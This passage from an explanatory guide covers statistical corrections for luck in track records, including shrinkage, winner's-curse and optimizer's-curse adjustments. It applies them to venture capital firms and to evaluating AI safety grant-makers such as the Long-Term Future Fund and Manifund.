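To test whether the rest came from skill at choosing companies, the researchers looked at how other firms had done in the same areas at the same time. A firm that backed Californian software companies just before a boom would probably have had early successes even if it had chosen the companies at random. The researchers therefore estimated persistence using only the part of early success that other firms' results could predict. This removed most of the effect of picking or helping particular companies, but the estimate was as large as before.

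When the successful firms moved into industries and regions that were new to them, they chose no better than firms without early success. This suggests that they may not have been especially good at spotting promising industries.

Firms with early successes did change how they invested. They joined larger groups of investors, saw more deals and moved towards later funding rounds, when it is easier to tell which companies are doing well. Adjusting for these changes removed most of the remaining persistence. Entrepreneurs often choose among several investors, and Nanda and colleagues cite evidence that entrepreneurs accept lower valuations from prestigious firms. A venture firm's reputation can therefore let it invest in a good company, while someone buying shares on a stock exchange needs only to pay the market price.

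This can turn luck into real persistence. Suppose 1,000 equally skilled firms each make ten investments, and each investment has a 20% chance of success. By luck alone, about 322 firms will have three or more successes. Entrepreneurs assume these firms are more skilled and offer them better deals, which succeed 24% of the time. The other 678 firms are left with deals that succeed 18% of the time. The overall success rate is still about 20%, but the early winners now do better on average with each new set of investments.

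These firms would pass a persistence test on new cases, even though they have no more skill than the rest. Their advantage is real, but it comes from their deals. If the two groups swapped deals, they would swap success rates. This is a milder form of the model described earlier, in which each success makes the next more likely. It differs from the lucky forecaster's case because a forecaster who wins a tournament doesn't get easier questions the following year.

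The evidence for this explanation is strong but indirect. A firm that happened to invest in a booming industry may have learned more there, or hired better people with the profits, so its later success could reflect skill gained through luck. Nanda and colleagues also cite research that found large, lasting differences between partners within the same firm, which access through the firm's reputation can't easily explain. Counting public offerings also treats a modest success the same as an enormous one, so a firm with a rare talent for finding the largest successes might not stand out.

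The advantage also fades as firms' success rates gradually converge. Differences between firms last for a decade or more, but a reputation from the 1990s is a poor reason to choose a firm now.

Whether the cause of a good record matters depends on what the record is for. Someone investing in a fund can reasonably prefer a firm with good access, because the fund's investors share the profits from better deals however the firm got them. Someone who hires the firm's partners to judge companies elsewhere may lose that advantage, since the firm's name attracted the entrepreneurs. The cause also matters when judging how much credit a firm, or a grant-maker, deserves for the success of what it funded. If a promising company had five offers and chose the most famous investor, it might have done just as well with any of the other four.

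## Decide how much of the winner's result to keep

A client who knows that luck inflated a winner's record still has to decide how much of the record to believe. Ignoring it would waste real evidence, since good forecasters in a mixed pool do tend to stay ahead. The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves an observed result towards the pool average:

estimated skill = pool average + reliability × (observed result − pool average)

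The client finds the average result of the whole pool, including the people who left, and subtracts it from the winner's result to get the winner's lead. The client then multiplies the lead by the reliability to get the part worth keeping, and adds that part to the average.

### Work out the discount

The formula follows from the model in which each result is skill plus luck. Let *S* be the amount by which someone's skill exceeds the pool average, and *L* their luck. We observe a lead of S + L. If we keep a fraction *r* of it, our estimate of S is wrong by rL − (1 − r)S. Skill and luck are independent, so the average squared error is

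r² × luck variance + (1 − r)² × skill variance

Keeping too much lets in luck (the first term), and keeping too little throws away skill (the second). The total is smallest when

r = skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance)

which is the reliability. If skill and luck both follow bell curves, no other rule that uses the same results has a smaller average error.

Suppose 100 forecasters have skill with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and luck with a standard deviation of 1 in each period. The skill variance is 0.25 and the luck variance is 1, so one period's results have a reliability of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Averaging 12 periods cuts the luck variance to 1/12 and raises the reliability to 0.75.

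| | After one period | After 12 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of observed results | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Expected top result | 2.80 | 1.45 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Top forecaster's expected skill | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| Range with a 95% chance of containing that skill | −0.32 to 1.44 | 0.60 to 1.58 |

The top result after 12 periods is about half as high as the top result after one, but the forecaster who achieved it has about twice the expected skill of the one-period winner. The one-period winner could easily have below-average skill.

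The winner needs no further deduction for having come first out of 100, because forecasters who score 2.80 have an average skill of 0.56 whether or not anyone beats them. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) makes the general point that learning who won doesn't change a conclusion already reached by applying Bayes' rule to all the results. With 1,000 forecasters, the top score after one period would be about 3.62 and the winner's expected skill 0.72, still a fifth of the score. This reasoning holds only if the client has the right figures for the pool's average and its spread of skill.

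### Estimate reliability from repeated results

The client has to estimate the reliability from the results. One way is to split the record in half, for example into odd-numbered and even-numbered periods. As before, the correlation *c* between the pool's scores on the two halves estimates the reliability of either half. The reliability of the whole record is

2c / (1 + c)

In the example, each half has six periods and the expected correlation between halves is 0.6, so the reliability over all twelve periods is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. For Good Judgment Project volunteers who worked alone, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.74 between random halves of a volunteer's questions, which implies a reliability of about 0.85 for all of them.

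The estimate is much less certain in a small pool. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, so the winner's estimated skill could be from 0.91 to 1.21. With 12 forecasters and the same correlation, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.87. A client with a pool that small would do better to use the correlation from a larger pool of similar people.

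James-Stein shrinkage, named after two statisticians, needs no split. It estimates the reliability from the spread of the scores and a separate estimate of luck:

1 − (k − 2) × luck variance / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Here *k* is the number of competitors. If the formula gives a negative number, the reliability is treated as zero and everyone's estimate is the pool average. In the example with 12 periods, the sum of squared distances should be about 33 and the luck variance is 1/12, so the formula gives 1 − 98 × 0.0833/33, which is again 0.75.

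### Choose a method that suits the decision

Shrinkage gives a single best estimate. Some decisions call for something else.

| Method | What the user gets | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out questions | A score that selection did not inflate | New results come quickly, or the record is long enough to split |
| James-Stein shrinkage | A best estimate of skill | The whole pool's results are available and cover similar numbers of cases |
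| Deflated Sharpe ratio | A level of confidence that a strategy beats a benchmark for luck | An investor must accept or reject a backtest and knows how many strategies the designer tried |
| Confidence intervals for selected winners | A range of plausible true values | The pool is too small or too unusual for a good estimate of how skill varies |

Testing on hold-out questions requires the fewest assumptions, but setting them aside from an existing record leaves less evidence for choosing the winner. In simulations of a job-training trial, Andrews and colleagues found that choosing the best site with half the data, instead of all of it, lowered the chosen site's true effect by more than a quarter on average. Waiting for new questions avoids this loss.

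Shrinkage can also use the results that led to the selection. In the invented audit, the consultancy's lead forecaster beat the crowd by 0.015 on 40 questions and by 0.002 on 25 later ones, or by 0.010 overall. The standard deviation due to luck in a lead over 65 questions is up to 0.012. If the firm's forecasters are as good as the crowd on average and their skill has a standard deviation of 0.01, the reliability is about 0.39. The client should multiply the 0.010 lead by 0.39 and expect a lead of about 0.004, a fifteenth of the 0.06 the firm advertised.

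The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado devised, is closer to a test than an estimate. It starts from the standard error of the measured Sharpe ratio, which TraderMath's *Deflated and Probabilistic Sharpe Ratios* gives as approximately

√[(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) / (T − 1)]

where *S* is the Sharpe ratio per period, *T* the number of periods, γ₃ the skewness of the returns and γ₄ their kurtosis. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasional large losses has negative skewness and high kurtosis, both of which increase the error. The investor then checks how many standard errors separate the measured ratio from the best ratio that luck should produce in a search of that size.

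Suppose a backtest covers 60 months and has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.30, with a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6. The standard error of the Sharpe ratio is about 0.155. If the designer tried only this strategy, the benchmark is zero and the confidence level is 97%. If this strategy was the best of 50 independent attempts, the benchmark is about 0.29 and the confidence level falls to 52%. An investor can reject the backtest on that basis, but can't use the 52% to estimate the strategy's future return.

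### Put a range around the winner's result

The job-training trial, JOBSTART, shows what confidence intervals for winners add. It tested programmes for young high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. At a centre in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years, while effects at the other 12 sites were small and statistically insignificant. The government then tried to copy the San Jose programme at 12 new sites. Participants there earned an estimated $1,135 less than the control group, a result consistent with no effect.

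The winner's curse seems an obvious explanation. In simulations based on the 13 sites, Andrews and colleagues found that the usual estimate for the winning site was too high nearly 90% of the time, typically by almost $2,000. A standard 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

Their conditional method corrects for this by considering only cases in which the same site wins. Its estimate is the true effect at which a winning result would be equally likely to fall above or below the observed one, given that it had to beat the runner-up's. Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 1 and the winner scores 2.80. If the runner-up scored 1.00, the corrected estimate is 2.75. If the runner-up scored 2.40, it falls to 1.35. If the runner-up scored 2.70, it is about −4, because a poor performer that needed enormous luck to win would usually win narrowly.

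*Valuing Winners* notes that the conditional method's confidence intervals can become infinitely long when the leaders are this close. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method for most purposes. It first calculates a wide interval that allows for every candidate at once, then applies the conditional method within it.

San Jose's lead was so large that both corrections changed its estimate by $3 at most, and the replication results fell outside the range that the corrected estimates predicted. The researchers conclude that luck in the selection can't by itself explain the failure. Another possible reason is that the San Jose centre had close ties to local employers, which the new sites may have been unable to copy. The researchers had to reconstruct the original study's margins of error, but fairly large changes to them didn't alter the conclusion.

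Shrinkage would have reduced San Jose's estimate much more than the conditional method. The researchers' calibration implies that real differences accounted for little more than a quarter of the variance between the 13 estimates, so a uniform discount would have removed most of San Jose's lead. Unlike the conditional method, shrinkage takes into account how rare large effects were at the other sites. But a separate trial had also found large effects at the San Jose centre, which favours the smaller correction in this case. Thirteen sites are also too few to estimate the spread of true effects with much confidence.

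The choice of method matters more when many candidates are close together. In 50 American urban areas, Andrews and colleagues also looked at the neighbourhoods where poor children had gone on to earn the most. The selected neighbourhoods' average advantage in adult income was 12.3 percentile points before correction, 10.3 with the hybrid method and 8.2 with the conditional method. The average interval was 1.1 points wide before correction and 3.6 with the hybrid method. With the conditional method it was 21.5 points wide, which is too wide for most decisions.

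These methods first covered only the top performer, but clients also hire runners-up and dismiss whoever comes last. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends them to every position in a league table. The estimates for low-ranked performers are too low for the same reason that the winner's is too high.

### How the corrections compare in simulations

In *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, Pav (2026) tested seven corrections and two baselines on simulated investment strategies. In one set of tests, he imagined two researchers. Alice tries many different ideas, Bob tries a few versions of one idea, and each presents their best backtest. A good correction should show whose strategy is really better.

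Pav ran 60,000 simulated searches, each with 10 to 2,500 strategies and six months to eight years of daily returns. The table shows the rank correlation between each corrected result and the chosen strategy's true Sharpe ratio. The last column comes from a second set of simulations, in which the strategies' returns rose and fell together.

| Correction | Independent returns | Highly correlated returns (0.75 to 0.9) |
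|---|---|---|
| James-Stein shrinkage | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| GMLEB (threshold) | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| SURE (threshold) | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Subtracting the expected maximum | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Empirical Bayes (threshold) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Conditional method, median estimate | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Conditional method, most likely value | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Baseline: no correction | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Baseline: pool average | 0.02 | 0.01 |

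The threshold methods treat leads below a certain size as zero and reduce larger ones by a fixed amount. James-Stein shrinkage did best overall, and Pav recommends it partly because it is simple. The conditional method did badly because it gave extreme estimates when the top two strategies were close. Pav didn't test the hybrid method, which was designed to prevent those extreme estimates.

Subtracting the expected maximum tends to correct too much when skill differs. In the 12-period example, the luckiest of 100 equally skilled forecasters would average 0.72. Subtracting that from the winner's 1.45 leaves about 0.72, but her expected skill is 1.09. The subtraction would be right if she had been as lucky as the luckiest person in the pool, but she probably won with less luck and more skill.

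Much of James-Stein's advantage came from identifying the searches whose strategies varied widely in quality. When Pav grouped the searches by how much true quality varied, James-Stein's correlation within the groups was between 0.17 and 0.52. He calls the study preliminary, and his simulated returns follow a bell curve, which real returns often don't.

The last column shows what goes wrong when competitors share their luck. Suppose the skill variance is 0.25 and the luck variance is 1, but half of the luck variance comes from luck shared by the whole pool. The variance between the competitors' scores is then only 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. A client who puts a luck variance of 1 into the James-Stein formula gets a negative reliability and discards the whole lead. With the correct figure of 0.5, the reliability is a third.

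Leaving the winner's result uncorrected is also reasonable when one competitor is far better than the rest. Pav found that the raw result was nearly unbiased in that case, and Andrews and colleagues found much the same for San Jose.

### The optimizer's curse

The same problem affects choices among options that have no track record, such as proposed projects. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. This happens because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses this to explain why second dates are less exciting than first ones.

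Smith and Winkler give an example with three options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This disappointment is smaller when the options clearly differ. If their true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* raised the disappointment figure from 0.22. If the true values are 3 apart, the average disappointment is only 0.07 and the chance is 98%.

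The option with the highest estimate may still be the right choice. Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains that people expect too much from the options they choose, and that these errors add up over many choices. Suppose a foundation picks the better-looking of two equally good proposals in each of 50 fields. Each chosen proposal's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, so the forecast for the programme is too high by the same amount per grant. Adding more fields doesn't help, because the errors tend to be in the same direction and don't cancel out.

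Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate according to its own uncertainty, which can change which option is chosen. Suppose projects of a certain kind have an average value of 4, with a standard deviation of 3. One proposal has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 6, and another has an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 2. Their reliabilities are 0.20 and 0.69, so the corrected values are 5.2 and 6.8, and the second proposal is the better choice.

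### When one discount doesn't fit everyone

Forecasters with different numbers of cases need separate discounts for the same reason. In the pool of 100, someone with a lead of 2.0 after two periods has a reliability of 0.33 and an expected skill of 0.67. Someone with a lead of 1.0 after 20 periods is the better hire, because their reliability and expected skill are both 0.83.

A client who doesn't know the full pool lacks the average to shrink towards. If a firm shows only the top ten of its 100 forecasters after 12 periods, those ten will average about 1.0. Shrinking the winner's 1.45 towards 1.0 gives 1.34, but her expected skill is 1.09. A client who can't get the full list should shrink towards an outside figure, such as the crowd's score on the same questions, and try several values for the reliability.

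Reliability also measures skill only during the period of the record, and skill can change. If the correlation between forecasters' true skill this year and next year is 0.7, the winner's expected skill next year is 0.7 × 1.09, or 0.76. The correlation between one year's scores and the next year's already reflects these changes.

The formula can also fail if skill doesn't follow a bell curve. In simulations of the neighbourhood study, Andrews and colleagues found that intervals based on a bell curve contained the true value as little as 1% of the time in some urban areas and over 80% in others. A more flexible correction, Tweedie's formula, uses the shape of all the observed scores. As *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, a paper on genetics, explains, it doesn't require knowing how the true values are distributed. If luck has a standard deviation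 of 1, the corrected score is

z + slope of log p(z)

where *z* is the observed score and p(z) is how common such scores are. When all the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.25, the slope is −z/1.25, so the corrected score is 0.2z, the same as before. Genetic studies have enough results to estimate the slope well. A pool of 50 forecasters usually has only one or two scores near the winner's, which is where the client needs the slope.

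### Large hits can be real and still say little about skill

A hit is a grant, investment or project successful enough to dominate a portfolio's total value. Someone may have overestimated what the hit was worth, or the funder may have been lucky to get it. These two kinds of luck need separate corrections.

Suppose a foundation estimates that one of its grants did $100 million worth of good. Grants of this kind typically do $1 million worth, but their true value typically varies by a factor of ten, and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten as well. The reliability on a scale of powers of ten is then 0.5, so the corrected value is halfway between $1 million and $100 million on that scale, or $10 million. But if an investor sold shares for $100 million, the amount is known and needs no correction, however unusual it is.

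Even an accurate track record can be weak evidence of skill. Suppose 10% of funders are skilled and have a 2% chance of a hit with each grant, while the rest have a 1% chance. A hit is worth 1,000 units and other grants are worth nothing. A funder with exactly one hit in 20 grants has produced an average of 50 units per grant. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this funder is skilled has risen from 10% to only about 15%. We should expect its future grants to produce about 11.5 units each, compared with 11 for a funder chosen at random.

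If this hit had been worth 100,000 units instead of 1,000, and skill had no effect on the size of hits, the chance that the funder is skilled would still be 15%. Shrinkage based on total value, using a reliability of about 0.016 calculated from ordinary hits, would wrongly predict 92 units per future grant. Counting hits avoids this error, although it would miss a funder whose talent is finding the largest ones.

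Reliability is also hard to estimate when hits are rare. Ten such funders with 20 grants each would have about two hits between them, and the one or two funders with those hits would account for nearly all of the variation in results. Splitting each funder's grants into halves would hardly help, because most halves would contain no hits. In this example, even two hits in 100 grants would raise the chance that a funder is skilled to only about 14%, because an ordinary funder averages one hit per 100 grants and often gets two.

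## Evaluate an AI safety funder from all its grants

Some funders aim for a few very large successes and expect most of their grants to fail. Karnofsky (2016) made the case for this approach in *Hits-based giving*, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, says it has helped its main donors give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

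### The case for accepting failure

Karnofsky compares two $1 million grants. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky suspects that much of the best philanthropy resembles the risky grant.

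Karnofsky's evidence includes the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. One success of that size could make up for many failures. But Karnofsky found these examples by looking at past successes, and he doesn't count the similar gambles that failed. If risky grants like the one in his example succeed 5% of the time instead of 10%, they prevent only 250 deaths per $1 million, half as many as the safe grant. A funder's own record usually contains so few successes that it may not settle which rate is right.

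This approach relaxes some of the usual checks before a grant, so results matter more. Karnofsky argues that a funder looking for hits shouldn't insist on strong evidence, defer to experts or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He also argues that it shouldn't reject all proposals from its staff's friends, because some of the best ideas may come from them. He proposes safeguards, such as disclosing these friendships to whoever approves the grant, but outsiders can rarely check how well they work.

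A high failure rate is therefore not in itself a criticism of such a funder, and most of the value should come from its successes. But a list of successes doesn't show how many grants the funder made to get them, and the approach only works if the successes are valuable enough to make up for the failures.

### Twenty equally good funders

Suppose 20 funders make 30 grants each, and every grant has a 3% chance of a hit. The average funder gets 0.9 hits, but some get more than others by chance.

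| Hits in 30 grants | Chance for one funder | Expected number of the 20 funders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 8.0 |
| One | 37% | 7.4 |
| Two | 17% | 3.3 |
| Three or more | 6% | 1.2 |

The chance that at least one funder has three or more hits is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%. That funder can truthfully list three great successes, while about eight of the others have none to list, even though they all chose their grants equally well. A funder with twice the hit rate would still have only a 27% chance of three or more hits, so one of the other funders would often have the longest list.

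A funder's list of successes also grows as it spends more. A funder that made 300 of these grants would expect nine hits even if its judgement were no better. Coefficient Giving's list of achievements includes saving over 100,000 lives through health grants, and readers can compare that total with what the grants cost. Its entry on AI safety describes support for people and organisations "that have gone on to do field-defining work", which leaves out the grantees that didn't. The organisation itself says that philanthropy has poor feedback loops. A foundation can keep making bad grants for as long as it has money, whereas a company that never makes a profit eventually closes.

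Mistaking luck for skill can also send money to the wrong people. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that Manifund's regranting programme is easy to expand, partly because Manifund can increase the budgets of regrantors who make good grants. If the 20 funders were regrantors and Manifund doubled the budgets of those with three or more hits, each grant would still have a 3% chance of being a hit. The lucky regrantors might then attract better proposals, as successful venture capital firms do.

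### A review of two whole rounds

The Long-Term Future Fund supports work to reduce risks to humanity's future, including risks from AI. In 2021 Nuño Sempere, the Samotsvety forecaster, reviewed 23 of its 28 grants from November 2018 and April 2019. He left out the other five, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He therefore didn't choose grants by their results, and the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

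| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere worked alone and relied mostly on quick web searches. He couldn't tell what had happened with the six grants in the last row, which received 36% of the money. He was at first inclined to count missing information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find. The share of the 23 grants that met or exceeded expectations therefore lies between 48%, if all six failed, and 74%, if all six succeeded.

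Sempere mentioned a success rate of 30% to 40%. He didn't explain the figure, but counting the five omitted grants as failures would give a rate of 39% by number of grants and 33% by amount of money.

He found this rate disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought instead that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. Another noticed that among the grants with a clear result, about as many beat expectations as met or fell short of them, and concluded that the fund's expectations had been about right.

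A fund can be too cautious. For example, a fund might receive 1,000 proposals, of which 990 are conventional and worth 1 unit each on average, and ten are strange and worth 200 each on average. If it picked only the best conventional proposals, worth 2 units each, almost every grant might succeed. But choosing by lottery from all 1,000 would yield about 3 units per grant on average.

Sempere replied that a low success rate would be encouraging only if grants were either enormously valuable or worthless, like lottery tickets. If their value instead ranges continuously from small to enormous, a fund that is good at finding the best grants should also have many moderate successes, and repeated failure suggests that it isn't good at finding either.

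Sempere's categories can't settle the argument because they compare each grant with expectations. A small project that did slightly better than planned and a success worth a thousand times as much would both appear in the top row. One of the 23 grants could have produced 99% of the total value, even if it fell short of expectations. He agreed that leaving out total value was one of the weaker parts of his review.

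The review is still useful evidence of how often the fund's grants worked out, as judged by one careful outsider. Researchers with well-defined plans seemed to have done better, but he suspected that hindsight might have led him to judge some failed plans as vague. A donor would also need to check whether the same people still choose the grants. The fund had different managers before these two rounds, and by 2021 readers were warning that it had changed again.

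### When a funder or a critic chooses the examples

In 2025, shortly after joining Manifund's staff, Richardson reviewed six of its grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. He liked three of them: $143,200 to the research group that became Timaeus, $37,000 to ChinaTalk, and $9,000 for an annual overview of AI safety research. He thought the other three were a poor fit for the programme: $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI, $250,000 for a publication from the Center for AI Safety, and $100,000 to SaferAI, which studies risk management. He liked half of the grants, but they received $189,200 in total, compared with $550,000 for the other half.

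The second group aren't failures, either. Richardson's main objections were that some of these organisations already had other large funders, and that one regrantor had funded a project from his own organisation. That project had launched only two weeks earlier, so there were hardly any results to judge. His review helps applicants and donors understand what Manifund is looking for, but six grants that a staff member picked can't show how often its grants succeed. Manifund publishes its regrants with amounts and dates, so anyone can draw a fairer sample.

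Critics can make the same mistake by picking out a funder's failures. *Review of Past Grants*, a 2024 post, highlights a $100,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to a company that planned a video game about how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the post's author could find no trace of the game. The fund manager who had evaluated the proposal agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, but replied that most early-stage projects produce nothing.

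The author says other grants were worse but doesn't say how many. According to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, the fund paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. If 90% had been excellent, a critic could still have picked examples from more than 30 bad ones.

### Judging methods and spending

Some evaluators examine how a funder makes decisions instead of waiting for the results of its grants. Townsend (2023) did this in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* for Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities and funds. Longview, which also advises large donors, showed him all or part of its reasoning on six past grants or investigations. It also shared its internal procedures and some information on all of the fund's own grants. He judged the procedures sound and recommended the fund, but found no clear reason to prefer it to the Long-Term Future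 Fund.

An evaluation like this can reveal careless decisions, but sensible procedures don't guarantee good results. Giving What We Can had about ten researcher-days for each funder, including planning, and Townsend saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded. His employer had also started the fund and run its communications. He discloses all of this prominently, so readers can discount his conclusion.

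More recent publications mostly cover spending or give opinions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main funders of AI safety, reports the size of each round in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The rounds from 2019 to 2024 add up to about $111 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) goes through all 89 organisations the fund recommended in 2025 and estimates that 86% of about $34 million went to AI. These sources show the complete pool of grantees, which is more than many funders offer, but they don't cover what the grantees achieved.

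*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is lukewarm about Manifund and describes Open Philanthropy's spending as inefficient. The reviewer had kept a list of such funders for several years and had looked briefly at about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants. But the verdicts depend heavily on whether the reviewer agrees with the research a funder supports. A Manifund staff member responded by asking the reviewer to judge regrantors by their grants instead of their "vibe".

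The same review criticises Longview for publishing so little. One of Longview's grantmakers agreed that the public evidence wasn't great, and offered more information to people seriously considering giving over $100,000. That offer won't help most donors to the fund Townsend evaluated. According to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, 2,171 donors gave it $1.5 million in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Donors now have an annual report with an overview of the grants.

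### Asking successful people what helped them

A funder can also ask people who now do important work what led them to it. This can uncover influences that no list of grants would include. In the discussion of the video game, one fund manager knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of *Universal Paperclips*, a popular game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Another knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through it, and guessed that one or two people in Open Philanthropy's survey would have mentioned the game if asked.

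Such surveys are prone to survivorship bias. Suppose 1,000 people try to enter a field, 600 of them attend a funder's workshop, and 100 eventually succeed. Even if the workshop makes no difference, about 60 of those 100 will have attended it. A survey of only the 100 would show that most of them attended, and many might sincerely say that it had helped.

If attendance raises the chance of success from 7% to 12%, then 72 of the 600 who attended and 28 of the other 400 succeed. The survey finds that 72% of successful people attended, compared with 60% if the workshop had no effect. We can't interpret either figure without knowing that 60% of everyone who tried had attended. Knowing that, we can estimate that the workshop produced 30 extra successes, because only 42 of the 600 would have succeeded without it. This estimate assumes that the people who chose to attend were no more promising than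 the rest.

That assumption often fails. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, cites the training programme MATS as something important that grew out of a small early grant. Open Philanthropy first gave the programme $250,000 in 2019, and MATS now reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But it accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and many people that good would probably have entered the field anyway. If 60% would have done so, the programme raised the share by only about 20 percentage points.

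### When several funders claim the same success

Timaeus, one of the grantees Richardson liked, received its first $143,200 from four of Manifund's regrantors and later got $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have got the later money anyway, and credits Manifund mainly with helping it start several months sooner. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland believes the early public support contributed significantly to securing the later grants.

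Each funder should claim only its counterfactual credit, the part of the outcome that wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose an organisation produces 100 units of value after Funder A gives it $150,000 to start and Funder B gives it $500,000 to grow. If each funder counts the organisation's full value as its own success, they claim 200 units between them.

Without Funder A, the organisation would have had an 80% chance of starting anyway, six months late, and would then have produced 90 units. The expected value without A is 0.8 × 90, or 72, so A's credit is 28. Without Funder B, there was a 60% chance that someone else would have provided the money. Otherwise the organisation would have stayed small and produced 40 units. The expected value without B is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40, or 76, so B's credit is 24. A's grant was therefore much better value for money, but each funder's original claim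 was about four times too high.

Counterfactual credits don't always add up to the total. If the organisation needed both grants to exist, each funder gets credit for all 100 units. If either grant would have been enough, each funder gets zero, even though together they made all the difference. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each funder adds over every order in which they could have joined. It gives each funder 50 units in both cases, so it is better for dividing credit in a review. A funder deciding whether to give should still use the counterfactual, because a second grant adds nothing if another has already paid for everything.

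A grant can also free another funder's money for other projects. Suppose a fund gives $100,000 to a project worth 10 units that another funder would otherwise have supported. The other funder then spends its $100,000 on its next choice, worth 6 units. The fund's grant has added 6 units, although its list of successes will show the 10-unit project. Townsend examined Longview's wider grantmaking because other funders would have paid for many of the projects that the Emerging Challenges Fund supports.

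Matching makes double counting more tempting. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering some of its money as matching pledges, for example $2 for every $1 from outside donors. If a donor gives $50,000 and the fund adds $100,000, each may take credit for the full $150,000.

Sometimes a grantee's success has little to do with the grant's purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that set out to build software for checking clinical trial designs. After OpenAI released GPT-4, the team switched to AI safety and renamed itself Confirm Labs. A funder that counted this as an AI safety success would be choosing its measure after seeing the result. Some of the credit would also belong to the FTX Future Fund, which had supported the team too, and to whatever persuaded the team to switch.

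### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Funders have reasonable objections to evaluating every grant. Evaluation takes money and staff time, and the results of AI safety grants may be slow to appear, private or impossible to measure.

The cost looks manageable if funders evaluate only a sample of grants. People discussing *Review of Past Grants* suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. One of them calculated that 2% of three years' grants, at $1 million a year, would pay an outside reviewer $60,000 for four to six months' work. For the $12.16 million that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out in the period Bergal and colleagues cover, 2% would be about $243,000. The review would recover its cost if it improved later grants by about 2%, for example by moving one grant in fifty from a worthless project to an average one.

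Staff time is scarcer. One of the fund's managers said that agreeing on specific milestones with an applicant could easily double the time needed to evaluate a proposal. So a funder might set milestones only for its largest grants and judge the rest from the progress reports grantees already submit.

Because results can be slow, there is reason to set the review date in advance, for instance three years after each grant. Otherwise, a funder can announce successes immediately and describe failures as work in progress. The manager who had evaluated the video game said, almost two years later, that its makers might still publish something. Tournament questions that resolve early similarly distort forecasters' scores.

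Confidentiality makes it harder to publish an evaluation of grants than to carry one out. Fifty-two of the fund's grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked it not to publish reports on their grants. An outside reviewer could read about these grants in confidence and publish only the totals. Sempere similarly kept most of his verdicts on individual grantees private, partly because publishing a mistaken one could have harmed the grantee.

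The hardest objection to answer is that results are impossible to measure. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders* says the true test of this work is whether advanced AI turns out well, which will be known too late to guide funders. A review can only measure steps towards that goal, such as useful research or safer practices at AI companies, and people disagree about which steps help. But this problem limits every way of judging a funder, including using the funder's own list of successes.

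### How to review a funder

The evaluation should start with a list of every grant, including its date, amount, purpose and who chose it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already comes close to this. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a table of how much funding each organisation received and how much of it each group of advisers recommended. During a round, these advisers also enter how much good they think each additional dollar would do at each organisation. If the fund kept those figures and later scored the organisations' results, it could find out whose judgement was best.

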